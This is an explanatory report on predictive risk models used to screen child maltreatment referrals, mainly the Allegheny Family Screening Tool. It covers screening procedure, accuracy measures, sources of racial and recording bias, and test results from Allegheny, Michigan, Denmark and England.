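# Predictive Risk Models in Child Maltreatment Screening: Evidence on Accuracy, Bias, Outcomes and Caseworker Distrust

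## How referrals are screened and how a risk score enters the decision

In child protection, a predictive risk model is a statistical model that estimates the chance of a future event for a child, most often entry into foster care. It uses administrative data, meaning the government records that welfare offices, jails, health programmes and child protection agencies keep for their own purposes. Agencies in several countries have built or tried such models. They are commonly used at hotlines, where a worker has to decide fairly quickly whether to send an investigator to the family after someone reports a concern about a child.

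The most closely studied example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated model to aid decisions in a child protection system. Vaithianathan led the team that built the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein was a member. Audits of such models have mostly found fault with them, while several studies of tools in daily use, some by the developers, report neutral or favourable effects. Part of the disagreement is about what the score does. In Allegheny it informs a single decision, and only for one class of report, which is a smaller role than the public debate suggests.

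### From the hotline to a possible removal

In an invented case, a teacher in Pittsburgh, the county's main city, reports that two siblings aged 5 and 12 keep coming to school hungry and unwashed. Her report is a referral, the term for any report that a child may be suffering abuse or neglect. It reaches the county through a local hotline or ChildLine, the state hotline.

Pennsylvania sorts every referral into one of two legal classes. "Child protective services" (CPS) referrals allege abuse as defined by state statute, or severe neglect. "General protective services" (GPS) referrals mostly allege neglect, in the sense that poor care may be putting a child at risk. According to *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of technical reports published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, a CPS allegation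 meets the statutory threshold for an investigation regardless of the family's history, and the county must begin investigating within 24 hours. The law lets the county decide whether to investigate GPS referrals.

The county's software computes a risk score for both CPS and GPS referrals, but the score plays no part in the handling of CPS referrals, because it can only matter where staff have a choice. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) reports that about 82 percent of referrals have been GPS since the tool was introduced. The legal distinction between the two classes is not entirely clear-cut. In the data that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed, 29 percent of GPS referrals alleged inadequate physical care and 22 percent a caregiver's substance abuse, but 9 percent alleged physical maltreatment.

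The teacher's report is a GPS referral. It goes to a call screener, who recommends whether to investigate. The screener questions the caller and looks up everyone connected with the children, including parents, other adults at the address and any alleged perpetrator. A supervisor reviews the recommendation and makes the decision. Handling one referral typically takes 30 to 60 minutes, and the office received 15,768 referrals in 2017.

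Sometimes a worker visits the family before the screening decision, in what the county calls a field screen. Until 2016, staff had to do one before closing any GPS referral from a household with a child aged 6 or under. When the county introduced the AFST, it lowered that age to 3 and added some other triggers. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, the timing of the tool's introduction was unrelated to any other change in screening. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services records the field-screen change as taking effect with the tool, so a simple comparison of the years before and after 2016 would include the effects of both.

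If the supervisor screens the referral out, the county closes it without an investigation and may direct the family to other services. If the supervisor screens it in, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and has 60 days to reach a conclusion. The investigator and a supervisor then decide whether to open a case. In an open case, a social worker may monitor the family, or the family may receive voluntary or mandatory services. As a last resort, a court can order the child removed from the home and placed in foster care or elsewhere. A court can also order removal during the investigation.

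Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. Screeners and supervisors sent 44 percent of them for investigation. At least one child left home within three months in 9 percent of the investigated referrals and in 5 percent of all the referrals.

### What the AFST does with a referral

Before August 2016, screeners relied on professional judgement. The county expected them to consult its Data Warehouse, which links records on individuals across many public services. But they had little guidance on how to weigh the information, and managers could not tell whether anyone had looked at it. Screeners also did not find out what happened to the families afterwards, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes.

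The AFST reads and weighs records automatically. After entering a referral, the screener clicks to retrieve the linked records of the people it names. In the first version, these covered past child protection contact, county jail bookings, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction treatment, public benefits such as food stamps, and the ZIP code's poverty rate. The software turns the records into variables, such as the number of referrals about a child in the past 548 days. Earlier reports count even if investigators never confirmed them, until state law requires their deletion. Race is not among the variables, though the county acknowledges that others, such as criminal justice history, correlate with it.

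The model then multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results to estimate a probability for each child. To find the weights, the developers took 76,964 records from April 2010 to April 2014, each describing one child in one referral, and looked at what happened over the following two years. They tried more than 800 variables and kept 112. The first version consisted of two models. The first estimated the chance of removal within two years if the county screened the referral in, and the developers trained it only on referrals that staff had investigated. The second estimated the chance of a new referral within two years if the county screened this one out.

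The developers would have preferred to predict harm itself, but deaths and near-deaths were too rare. In roughly five years of data, they found only 21 children who had died or nearly died more than 50 days after a referral. Official findings of maltreatment were no use either, because they mean little for GPS referrals. So the developers settled on recorded events, and removal is now the only one the tool predicts. Removal is a proxy label, or stand-in, for maltreatment, and a poor one in that it reflects what officials and judges decided as well as what happened to the child. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services blurs this distinction on its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

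Screeners do not see the probability, which the software converts into a rank from 1 to 20. Each step covers five percent of the records in the development data, so a 20 means that the child's estimated chance of removal is in the range of the top five percent of children from 2010 to 2014. In the county's tests of the second version, about 55 percent of the records that scored 20 ended in removal within two years. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation that audited the tool, draws on earlier research in *The Devil is in the Details* to put the figure below half.

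The tool scores every child in the referral, including those not alleged to be victims, and in the last step shows the screener only the highest score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives an example that fits the two siblings, in which the older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11. The first version of the tool would have shown a 15. The second version, which dropped the re-referral model, would have shown a 12 without identifying the child it belonged to, a practice the ACLU's auditors criticise.

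The screener decides without a score when the county holds nothing on anyone in the referral beyond details such as age and address. As of April 2017, this was the case for about one referral in ten. Investigators and caseworkers do not see the score after screening, and under the county's original policy the courts did not see it either.

### Default rules, overrides and versions

The county has set default decisions for the highest and lowest scores, and it has changed the cut-offs more than once. Scores in between only inform the screening decision.

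| Period | Default: investigate | Default: close without investigation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or higher | None |
| From late 2018 | Highest score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | Highest score below 11, with every child aged 12 or over |
| By 2023 | Highest score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 | Highest score of 12 or lower, with every child aged 7 or over |

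County leaders set the original cut-off to catch as many as they could of the children who died or nearly died. It would have caught 49 percent of them, counting those whose injury came before or during the referral. Under the late-2018 rules, about 24 percent of referrals fell under the high-risk default and 4 percent under the low-risk one. In both cases the screen shows a text label, such as "High-Risk Protocol", instead of the score. The low-risk rule now covers families with much younger children. In 2019 it would not have covered the two siblings even if they had scored no higher than 10, because one of them was 5. Nor would it have covered a family with the same scores and children of 7 and 12, though by 2023 it would have.

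A supervisor can override the high-risk default but has to justify the decision in writing. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screening in a referral against the low-risk default needs no supervisor's approval. In the first version, the high-risk default was called a "mandatory screen-in", and an older Allegheny County Department of Human Services web page, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, states that allegations at that level "must be investigated". In practice, supervisors screened out a large share of these referrals. From December 2016 to November 2018, the county investigated 61 percent of "mandatory" referrals and 31 percent of those in the lowest category.

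The model also changed. The second version, from late 2018, used LASSO, a form of regression that sets the weights of unhelpful variables to zero. The developers removed the re-referral model because high scores on it could reflect custody disputes, in which people call repeatedly about the same conflict, and because it tended to over-represent Black children, since referral is the step with the largest racial disparity in the process. They also removed public benefits data and most behavioural health records, whose content no longer matched the data used to set the weights, and added birth records. At the screeners' request, they added the current allegation, which the first version had left out on the theory that the screener could judge it better.

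Later updates are harder to follow because the sources number them differently. Rittenhouse and colleagues date a third version from July 2019. The ACLU uses "V2.1" for the weights in force in 2021 and "V3" for a later model. A result for "the AFST" therefore applies to one set of weights and default rules, and may not hold for the next version.

Even when screeners have a tool, they may not consult it in time. In late 2017, short of staff and facing more calls than usual, screeners began sorting referrals by how serious the allegation sounded before running the score. A week or two later, some referrals in the "not serious" pile turned out to be high-risk according to the AFST. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services writes that it was lucky to notice, and it has monitored the delay since.

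### What the county hoped to gain

In an April 2024 research summary, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it wanted the tool to help screeners miss fewer children at risk of future maltreatment, send investigators to fewer families where maltreatment was unlikely, and use the available data in the same way as one another. The county has said throughout that the score should inform the screener's judgement, not replace it. Developing the tool cost $1,185,424, about a third of which paid for outside evaluations.

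The case for the tool rested largely on a study of past decisions. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, staff working without the tool screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones.

"Highest risk" here must refer to the model's own scores, applied to old referrals. The figures therefore show that screeners' decisions differed from the model's scores, but not which were right. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services does report evidence that supports the model. Among the children the model scored as highest-risk, half of those whom staff had screened in entered foster care within two years, and nine in ten of those whom staff had screened out were referred again. Of the lowest-risk referrals that staff investigated, 1 percent led to a placement.

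The 48 percent is harder to reconcile with the developers' own table from 2017, in which staff had investigated 24 percent of the low-risk group and 75 percent of the group that the tool would mark for mandatory investigation. Perhaps the two analyses defined "lowest risk" differently. The difference matters because the county investigated 48 percent of all GPS referrals between 2010 and 2016. If the published figure is right, screeners investigated the lowest-risk referrals as often as the average referral, which is much worse screening than the 2017 table implies, where they did so half as often.

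### How to read the accuracy figures

Claims about these models rely on a few measures, which one table can define. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 children are removed from home within two years, and a model flags 200 of the 1,000 as high-risk.

| | Removed within two years | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

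The 140 children whom the model flagged but who stayed at home are false positives. The 40 whom it did not flag but whom a court later removed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged children who have the predicted event, here 60 of 200, or 30 percent. The detection rate, which technical papers also call sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate, is the share of removed children whom the model had flagged, here 60 of 100, or 60 percent. The false positive rate is the share of children who stayed at home whom the model had flagged, here 140 of 900, or about 16 percent. In this table, 140 of the 200 flags, or 70 percent, are wrong, so a 16 percent false positive rate does not mean that 84 percent of flags are right.

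Accuracy, the share of all children the model classifies correctly, is close to useless here. This model classifies 820 of 1,000 children correctly, but one that never flagged anyone would classify 900 correctly.

All of these numbers depend on where the agency sets the cut-off. If it flags more children, the detection rate rises but precision usually falls. The area under the curve, or AUC, measures how well the model ranks children without requiring a cut-off. Pairing each of the 100 removed children with each of the 900 who stayed home gives 90,000 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the removed child has the higher score, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model ranks every pair correctly.

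With only two levels, flagged and not flagged, the table gives 60 × 760 = 45,600 correct pairs. Another 38,800 pairs are ties, because both children are flagged or neither is. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, which adds 19,400. The AUC is therefore 65,000 / 90,000, or about 0.72. A model with 20 ranks would break many of those ties, so its AUC could be higher.

A model can have a respectable AUC but low precision, particularly when the event it predicts is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 children are removed, and the detection and false positive rates stay the same, the model flags about 178 children, 30 of them correctly. Precision falls from 30 percent to 17 percent, while the AUC remains 0.72.

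None of these measures is based on maltreatment itself. A false positive may be a child who was maltreated but not removed from home, or one whose family got help in time.

### How widely agencies use such tools

The broadest count is the ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021), which covers all 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US territories. It found that agencies in at least 26 states and the District had considered predictive tools, and that jurisdictions in at least 11 states were using them at the time. One county was enough for a state to be counted. The survey relied on news reports, public records and agencies' own documents.

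In April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services named Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) among the places using decision aids like its own. It also estimated that about two thirds of states used a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment that workers fill in by hand. The Administration for Children and Families' *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 2026), a federal brief that argues for predictive models, states that most US agencies still depend on manual tools.

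A November 2025 executive order urged states to adopt technology such as predictive analytics in child welfare, StateScoop reported. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services offered state agencies $6 million to pilot models that assess children's risk of abuse and neglect, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

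## How administrative records can build bias into a score

A model built on administrative records can rate one group of families as riskier than another even when both are equally likely to harm a child and the statistical work is correct. The outcome the model is trained to predict may reflect an agency's decisions as well as harm. Some families leave more records than others, and the agency sees outcomes mainly for families it has investigated. Once workers use the scores, their decisions also produce the records for the next model. These four problems need separate evidence, and they do not all bias scores in the same direction.

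### The label is an official decision

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) is an account of the AFST that its developers co-wrote. It uses a thought experiment called the "oracle test" to show the limits of a proxy label such as removal. An oracle that knew with certainty which children would enter foster care would have an AUC of 1. But if officials removed children more readily from some families than from others in the same circumstances, the oracle's predictions would include that difference too. Chouldechova and colleagues note that racial differences in reporting, screening and investigation could make removal a closer stand-in for maltreatment in some groups than in others.

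In its 2019 report on the second version, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services calls it a valid concern that such models "may be predicting the risk of institutionalized or system response".

Other labels have the same weakness, including those in the Danish and Latin American models covered later. *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment* describes a New Zealand model that predicted a substantiated finding, which means child protection workers concluded that maltreatment took place. Such a finding still depends on whom the workers looked at and what they decided, even though it sounds closer to a measure of harm.

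### Some families leave more records

A father who gets addiction treatment through a public programme leaves a record that the county can link to his children, while one who pays a private clinic probably does not. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that agencies hold more data on poor families "simply by dint of being poor and on welfare".

Extra records do not automatically inflate a family's score. If the label measured harm accurately, the model would weight a treatment record only as much as it helped predict harm. The model would make a larger error with the father at the private clinic, because it would group him with parents who never needed treatment and probably underestimate his risk.

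The bias is worse if harm is more likely to be recorded for one group than another, because the label, the outcome the model is trained to predict, is then wrong too. Families who rely on public services have more contact with people who might report them, and families with an open case have a caseworker watching them. Saxena, Moon and colleagues studied notes from a child welfare agency in the Midwest in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) and concluded that caseworkers over-surveil parents.

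In an invented example, Groups A and B have 1,000 families each, and a child comes to harm in 10 percent of the families in each group. Group A relies more on public services, and the agency's records capture 60 percent of the harm there, compared with 30 percent in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families in which a child comes to harm | 100 | 100 |
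| Of these, recorded | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, not recorded | 40 | 70 |
| Rate of harm according to the records | 6% | 3% |

A model that matches these records exactly would give Group A an average risk of 6 percent and Group B 3 percent, although the true rate in both groups is 10 percent. It would still pass a calibration test, which checks whether predicted rates match recorded ones. If the agency followed the scores, it would concentrate its visits on Group A, although more of the harmed children it does not know about are in Group B.

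### Why leaving out race is not enough

Suppose the developers of this hypothetical model remove group membership from the inputs and keep one variable, whether the family has used a public clinic. In Group A, 800 families have used one, compared with 200 in Group B. For simplicity, assume that within each group, clinic users are no more likely than other families to have a child come to harm, or to have that harm recorded.

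The 1,000 clinic users then include 48 recorded cases from Group A and 6 from Group B, a rate of 5.4 percent. The 1,000 other families include 12 from Group A and 24 from Group B, a rate of 3.6 percent. The model therefore assigns 5.4 percent to every clinic user and 3.6 percent to everyone else. The average predicted risk is about 5.0 percent for Group A and 4.0 percent for Group B.

The gap has narrowed from 100 percent to about 27 percent, but the true gap is zero. Clinic use has no connection with harm here, and it raises the score only because it roughly indicates a family's group. With more variables that differ between the groups, the model could identify membership more accurately, and the gap would widen again. In the AFST, such variables may include criminal justice history and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth.

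Adding race back as an input would not help either, because in the example it would restore the full twofold gap. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the ethical review that the county commissioned would have allowed race as an input if it substantially improved the predictions, but a model that predicts a skewed label more accurately still produces skewed scores. Correcting the scores would require knowing how much harm goes unrecorded in each group, which the records do not show.

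The same difficulty affects attempts to correct a score after testing. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, among children with the highest scores, officials removed Black children more often than white children, and they considered adjusting the scores within each racial group to match these removal rates. The adjustment would make the tool more accurate if Black children with those scores were in more danger, but it would build bias into the scores if officials were quicker to remove Black children in the same danger.

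### Outcomes are missing for families no one investigated

Only 46,503 of the 76,964 records used to build the first AFST involved an investigation. For the other 30,461, nobody could observe whether an investigation would have led to the child's removal. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It matters for a hotline tool because screeners need a score for every family before anyone decides whether to investigate.

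The investigated families are not a random sample. Suppose screeners investigate a family with few past records only when the caller describes something alarming. Removals will then be fairly common among the investigated families with few records. A model that lacks the caller's account, as the first version of the AFST did, will overestimate the risk for families with few records when the caller said nothing alarming.

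Selection can also lower a group's scores. If screeners investigate Black families on weaker grounds than white families, a larger share of the Black families they investigate will be at low risk. A smaller share of those investigations will end in removal, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk for Black families. This would offset some of the effect of unequal recording, but it is hard to predict which effect is larger.

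Chouldechova and colleagues had some evidence on the missing families. Of the children whose referrals staff had screened out, 53 percent were referred again within two years, and staff investigated some of these new referrals. In preliminary analyses, the models still performed well on children who were soon referred again and then investigated. This is reassuring about families who were reported again, but it provides little evidence about the rest.

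Researchers who study bail can sometimes get around the problem because courts assign cases to judges roughly at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can observe what happens to those defendants. Chouldechova and colleagues thought this approach would not transfer directly to Allegheny, where screeners and supervisors work in the same office and their decisions are intertwined.

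### Scores influence the next set of records

Suppose the agency in the invented example acts on the scores and moves investigators from Group B to Group A. The share of harm that it records rises from 60 to 70 percent in Group A and falls from 30 to 25 percent in Group B. A new model built on these records would estimate the rate of harm at 7 percent in Group A and 2.5 percent in Group B. Group A would then look 2.8 times as risky as Group B, instead of twice as risky, although the true rate is still 10 percent in both. The developers could easily mistake the result of this feedback loop for confirmation that the first model was right.

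The AFST's developers chose removal as the label partly to limit this. A worker who saw a high score might be more inclined to substantiate an allegation, but the hotline staff who see the score do not decide on removals, and the investigators who have a say in removals do not see it. Training only on investigated referrals also helps, because investigating more referrals does not automatically raise the share of investigations that end in removal.

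Bias could also enter through the inputs, because the second version counts recent referrals and case openings. If a high score leads to an investigation and the investigator opens a case, the family may get a higher score the next time someone calls. That would be reasonable if the investigator had found a real danger, but it would be a problem if other families with the same troubles had no case on file because nobody had visited them.

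### How much of the difference is real

The invented example assumes that the groups have equal rates of harm. Defenders of predictive models point to evidence that these rates differ in real populations. Rittenhouse and colleagues, citing a 2021 overview by Drake and others, write that poverty is strongly correlated with maltreatment and that recent research suggests it is a cause. If so, a model that gives poorer families higher scores is partly measuring a real danger to children.

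Black families in the United States are more likely to be poor. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite several studies in which racial gaps in referrals, confirmed maltreatment and foster care shrank, and sometimes reversed, once researchers controlled for income or a proxy for it. They also cite a 2011 comparison in which national racial differences in substantiated abuse were largely consistent with differences in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. Biased reporting can't easily explain these health differences, because they don't depend on a caseworker's judgment.

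This is a strong objection to treating unequal scores as proof of bias, but it does not show that the records are accurate. The ratio of recorded harm between two groups equals the ratio of their true rates of harm multiplied by the ratio of their recording rates. If the true rate in Group A were 15 percent instead of 10, the agency would record 90 cases there and 30 in Group B. Group A would really be one and a half times as risky as Group B, but the records would make it look three times as risky.

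Controlling for income does not separate harm from the recording of harm, because low income may raise the chance of both. The birth statistics come from outside child protection, but they measure health rather than maltreatment. Data on harm to the same children, collected independently of the agency, would help.

### Hospital injuries as an outside check

The AFST's developers partly did this by matching the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. Most of the county's children use the hospital, so the data also cover families who are not on public programmes. The developers found that children with high scores on the first version of the tool had more hospital visits for injuries, and they repeated the test on the second version.

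The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of children who had it divided by the number who did not. An odds ratio of 1.73 means the odds of a later injury visit were 1.73 times as high for children whose referral met the high-risk rule as for the others. A ratio of 1 would mean no association. Cancer served as a placebo outcome because a maltreatment score should not predict it.

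| Hospital visit after the referral | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury classed as abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer (placebo) | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The score reflects more than officials' habits, which partly answers the objection about the label. The test is also relevant to the problem of missing outcomes, because it covered all 82,211 records, including those of children whose referrals staff had screened out. Each one-step rise in the score was also associated with about 0.07 more deaths and near-deaths per 1,000 children, although this estimate is based on few cases.

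The association is weaker for Black children in all three rows that concern harm. Their scores may depend more on official attention, and less on danger, than other children's scores do. But the odds ratio would also be smaller if Black children outside the high-risk group had more injuries than other children outside it, and we cannot distinguish between these explanations from the odds ratios alone.

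The placebo result only partly supports the county's conclusion that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries "only". The figures for Black children fit that conclusion. For non-Black children, the ratio for cancer was slightly higher than the ratio for abuse injuries, and its 95 percent confidence interval, from 1.16 to 2.43, excludes 1. This could be chance, because childhood cancer is rare. It could also be that high-scoring families use this hospital more, or that their records are easier to match, in which case some of the association with injuries is spurious too.

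Hospital records share some of the problems of agency records, because a doctor has to decide whether an injury looks like abuse. HealthDay's *Black Children Suspected of Experiencing Child Abuse at Higher Rates* describes a study in which Black patients had higher odds of being classed as suspected abuse cases, with an odds ratio of 1.10 after the researchers controlled for socioeconomic factors and hospital characteristics. Counting every injury avoids relying on the doctor's judgement but includes ordinary accidents.

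The main limitation is that each odds ratio compares children within a racial group. It shows that the score helps to sort children by their risk of injury among Black children and, separately, among non-Black children. Unequal recording could still mean that a Black child and a white child with the same score face different levels of danger, and testing for that would require comparing injury rates between races at each score. The test also cannot detect feedback from the tool, because the referrals date from 2010 to 2014, before the county had it.

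### Equal risk and unequal placement in Michigan

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) found that calls about Black children in Michigan were 55 percent more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. The gap was 1.1 percentage points, and about 2 percent of all calls led to placement.

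To make this comparison, Baron and colleagues had to solve a version of the selective labels problem, since nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child in foster care. They used the fact that Michigan's hotline sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, so chance largely determines who takes it. If a screener's calls almost never ended in placement, nearly all the children in those calls would stay at home. Because the calls are a fair sample, what happened to these children would be a good guide to the risk for all reported children. No screener has a placement rate quite that low, but many come close, and the researchers extrapolated from them. They did the same with investigators, whom local offices assign mostly by rotation.

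Screeners sent calls about Black children for investigation 5 percentage points more often than calls about white children with the same potential for maltreatment. Investigators then placed Black children 1.7 points more often; the average placement rate was 3.4 percent. The screeners' decisions accounted for 13 to 19 percent of the overall gap, and the investigators' decisions accounted for the rest.

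This finding bears most directly on the label, the outcome a model is trained to predict. A model trained on Michigan's placements would tend to reproduce the racial gap in investigators' decisions, even if it were trained only on investigated cases, as the AFST was. The gap in screeners' decisions matters for the missing outcomes because it shows that race can affect which families have outcomes in the training data. Baron and colleagues did not test a predictive model, so their result does not show how large the error would be in any actual score.

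Baron and colleagues also had no direct measure of maltreatment. They defined "potential for future maltreatment" as whether the agency would investigate the family again within six months if the child stayed at home, and an investigation is itself an official action. By this measure, risk in the reported population was slightly higher for white children (14.1 percent) than for Black children (12.9 percent). If people report Black families too readily, the measure overstates Black children's risk, and the true gap in placement is larger than the estimate. Severity is a more serious worry, because two children who would both face another investigation may not be in equal danger. But the gap in investigators' decisions was similar when the researchers measured risk by a later substantiated finding or a later placement instead.

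In *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (2024), Baron and three of the same colleagues found a gap of this kind in national data, so Michigan does not appear to be exceptional. Rittenhouse and colleagues applied a similar approach to Allegheny County in the years before it introduced the AFST, which are the years the tool's training data come from. They estimated that screeners were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child with the same potential for future maltreatment.

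The Michigan results suggest that a model trained on such decisions may err more by scoring white children too low than by scoring Black children too high. Among children with the potential for future maltreatment, 8.5 percent of calls about Black children ended in foster care placement, compared with 4.5 percent of calls about white children. Among children without that potential, placement rates differed little by race. Earlier research in Michigan had found that foster care improved outcomes for children whose placement depended on which investigator was assigned, so Baron and colleagues suggest that the state may be leaving too many white children in dangerous homes. If so, a model trained on these placements would underestimate the danger to those children, and lowering Black children's scores to close the gap would not protect them.

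## How accurately the models predict when tested on past records

Developers usually test a risk model on old records, where they already know the outcome of each case. They set the model's weights using one part of the records, score the cases in the other part, and compare the scores with what happened. The results range from respectable to poor, partly because researchers ran and judged the tests in different ways.

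### A flaw in the first Allegheny test

When the AFST went into use in 2016, its reported accuracy was too high because of two mistakes that Chouldechova and colleagues later found. First, the developers had set aside a random 30 percent of the children's records for testing, so one sibling could be in the training data and another in the test data. Siblings tend to stay at home or be removed together, so the training data contained information about some of the test outcomes. Second, the developers had chosen the removal model's 71 variables using all the records, including the test data. Chouldechova and colleagues write that finding the errors earlier would not have changed whether or how the county used the tool.

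In the corrected test, no child or referral appeared in both the training and test records. The researchers trained the models on 32,086 records and tested them on 14,417, all from referrals that staff had investigated. They rebuilt the AFST's removal model from the training records alone and compared this copy with four other methods. The rates below assume that the county flags the highest-scoring quarter of cases.

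| Method | AUC | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all variables | 0.70 | 49% | 21% |
| Copy of the AFST | 0.74 | 54% | 20% |
| Support vector machine | 0.77 | 57% | 20% |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 58% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 0.80 | 61% | 19% |

Random forest and XGBoost both combine hundreds of decision trees. Plain logistic regression performed worse with all of the roughly 800 variables than with the AFST's shorter list, probably because the larger model fitted quirks of the training records.

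About 13 percent of the children the county investigated between 2010 and 2016 were removed from home within two years. At that rate, about 29 percent of the children flagged by the AFST copy would be removed within two years, compared with about 32 percent of those flagged by XGBoost.

Among children with the top score of 20 on the AFST copy, officials removed 50 percent of the Black children and 30 percent of the white children from home. A white child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be removed as a Black child with an 18. The random forest showed a similar racial gap in removal rates at the highest scores.

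At the chosen cut-off, the false positive rate was also much higher for mixed-race children. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that some imbalance of this kind is unavoidable when removal rates differ between groups. In the first section's invented table, 10 percent of children leave home, precision is 30 percent, the detection rate is 60 percent and the false positive rate is 16 percent. If 20 percent of a second group of 1,000 children leave home, the model must flag 400 children, 280 of them wrongly, to have the same precision and detection rate. The false positive rate is then 35 percent (280 of the 800 who stay at home), more than double the rate in the first group.

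The Allegheny records also predate a legal change at the end of 2014, when Pennsylvania widened the group of people who must report suspected abuse, and referrals rose. A random sample of older records cannot show how accurately a model predicts after such a change, so testing it on the most recent cases, held back from training, is stricter.

Chor and colleagues (2025) predicted which of 12,621 young people in a Midwestern state would need a programme that helps to keep foster placements from breaking down. The study appears in the National Children's Advocacy Center's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Child Protection and Child Welfare* (2026), a bibliography with abstracts. Because the programme had limited places, they looked only at the 100 young people with the highest predicted need, and precision in that group was ten times the baseline. This is a narrower task than screening referrals,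 but the measure matches the decision the agency has to make.

Weak testing is common in this field. In a 2025 review, Bull and colleagues examined eleven studies of machine learning in child protection and rated all of them as having an unclear or high risk of bias, which here means flaws in method that could distort the reported performance. Only four of the studies described models that others could probably reproduce.

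### A higher AUC and a rarer event in Denmark

Rosholm, Bodilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive risk modeling for child maltreatment detection and enhanced decision-making*, reported a much higher AUC than the Allegheny test did. They started with the 195,639 referrals that Danish child protection services received from April 2016 to December 2017, then excluded those about unborn children, people over 17 or children without usable register data, which left 173,044. They trained on 70 percent of these and tested on the other 52,649. They kept all the children of one mother in the same part, which avoids the first Allegheny mistake.

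The model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within four months, the legal time limit for an investigation. Danish caseworkers do not use the model, which is separate from an earlier Danish pilot covered in the next section.

XGBoost was again the best method. Its AUC was 0.873 with the full registers, which include the parents' income, education and criminal records. The AUC was 0.859 with only the information caseworkers may legally consult. The extra data helped most with children new to the agency, raising the AUC from 0.86 to 0.90.

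The model with full data gave a score of 9 or 10 out of 10 to 76 percent of the referrals that ended in removal. But only 3.35 percent of all test referrals ended that way, so most high scores were false alarms. About 18 percent of the referrals that scored 10 ended in removal within four months. If an agency flagged every 9 and 10, about 13 percent of the flagged referrals would end in removal.

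The Danish model ranks cases better than any of the Allegheny models, as measured by AUC, but has less than half their precision. Its precision is lower because the event it predicts is about a quarter as common and the researchers counted only events that happened within four months.

### Why 24 English models failed

What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, concluded in 2020 that it had found no evidence that such models work well. It built models with four English local authorities, each of which chose two outcomes to predict. These included whether a case that staff had closed without action would come back within a year and escalate to a child protection plan or care, and whether a family that had finished an early help programme would need statutory services within a year.

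According to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021), the researchers decided before the analysis that a model would succeed if its average precision exceeded 0.65. None of the 24 models reached that threshold. Average precision is the average of the precision at each cut-off in the ranking, weighted by the rise in the detection rate from the previous cut-off. Ranking cases at random would give a value close to the share of cases with the outcome, which was between 2 and 17 percent.

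Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds* reports that the models missed four out of five children at risk on average, and that six in ten of their flags were wrong. Four correct flags in ten is still well above chance for outcomes this rare, so CYP Now's advice to ask whether predictions are "really any better than guessing" is harsher than the results justify.

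The researchers set the threshold in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit the results, but it was demanding. Rosholm and colleagues' best model scored 0.23 on a closely related measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, and would have fallen far short of the English threshold. They called their results on this measure "considerable" because removal was so rare, and 0.23 is about seven times what random ranking would give. The two studies therefore disagree partly about what score is good enough.

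The English models also had low AUCs, with only ten of the 24 above 0.65. The researchers called even a score above 0.65 an "easy win" because it mostly reflected the many children who were not at risk. They thought data on more cases might improve just over half of the models, but that data from further back in time probably would not help.

### Why AUCs from different studies cannot be ranked

Researchers often compare their model's AUC with those from other studies, but the comparisons below don't show which model is best, because the models ranked different children by their chance of different events. Rosholm and colleagues note that their AUC is higher than those in earlier studies, though they mention differences in method. *Better Together* (2025), which reports on a trial in Colorado, gives an AUC of 0.76 for the model used there and calls it slightly better than Allegheny's 0.72.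 A Latin American model covered in the next section has a reported AUC of 0.94.

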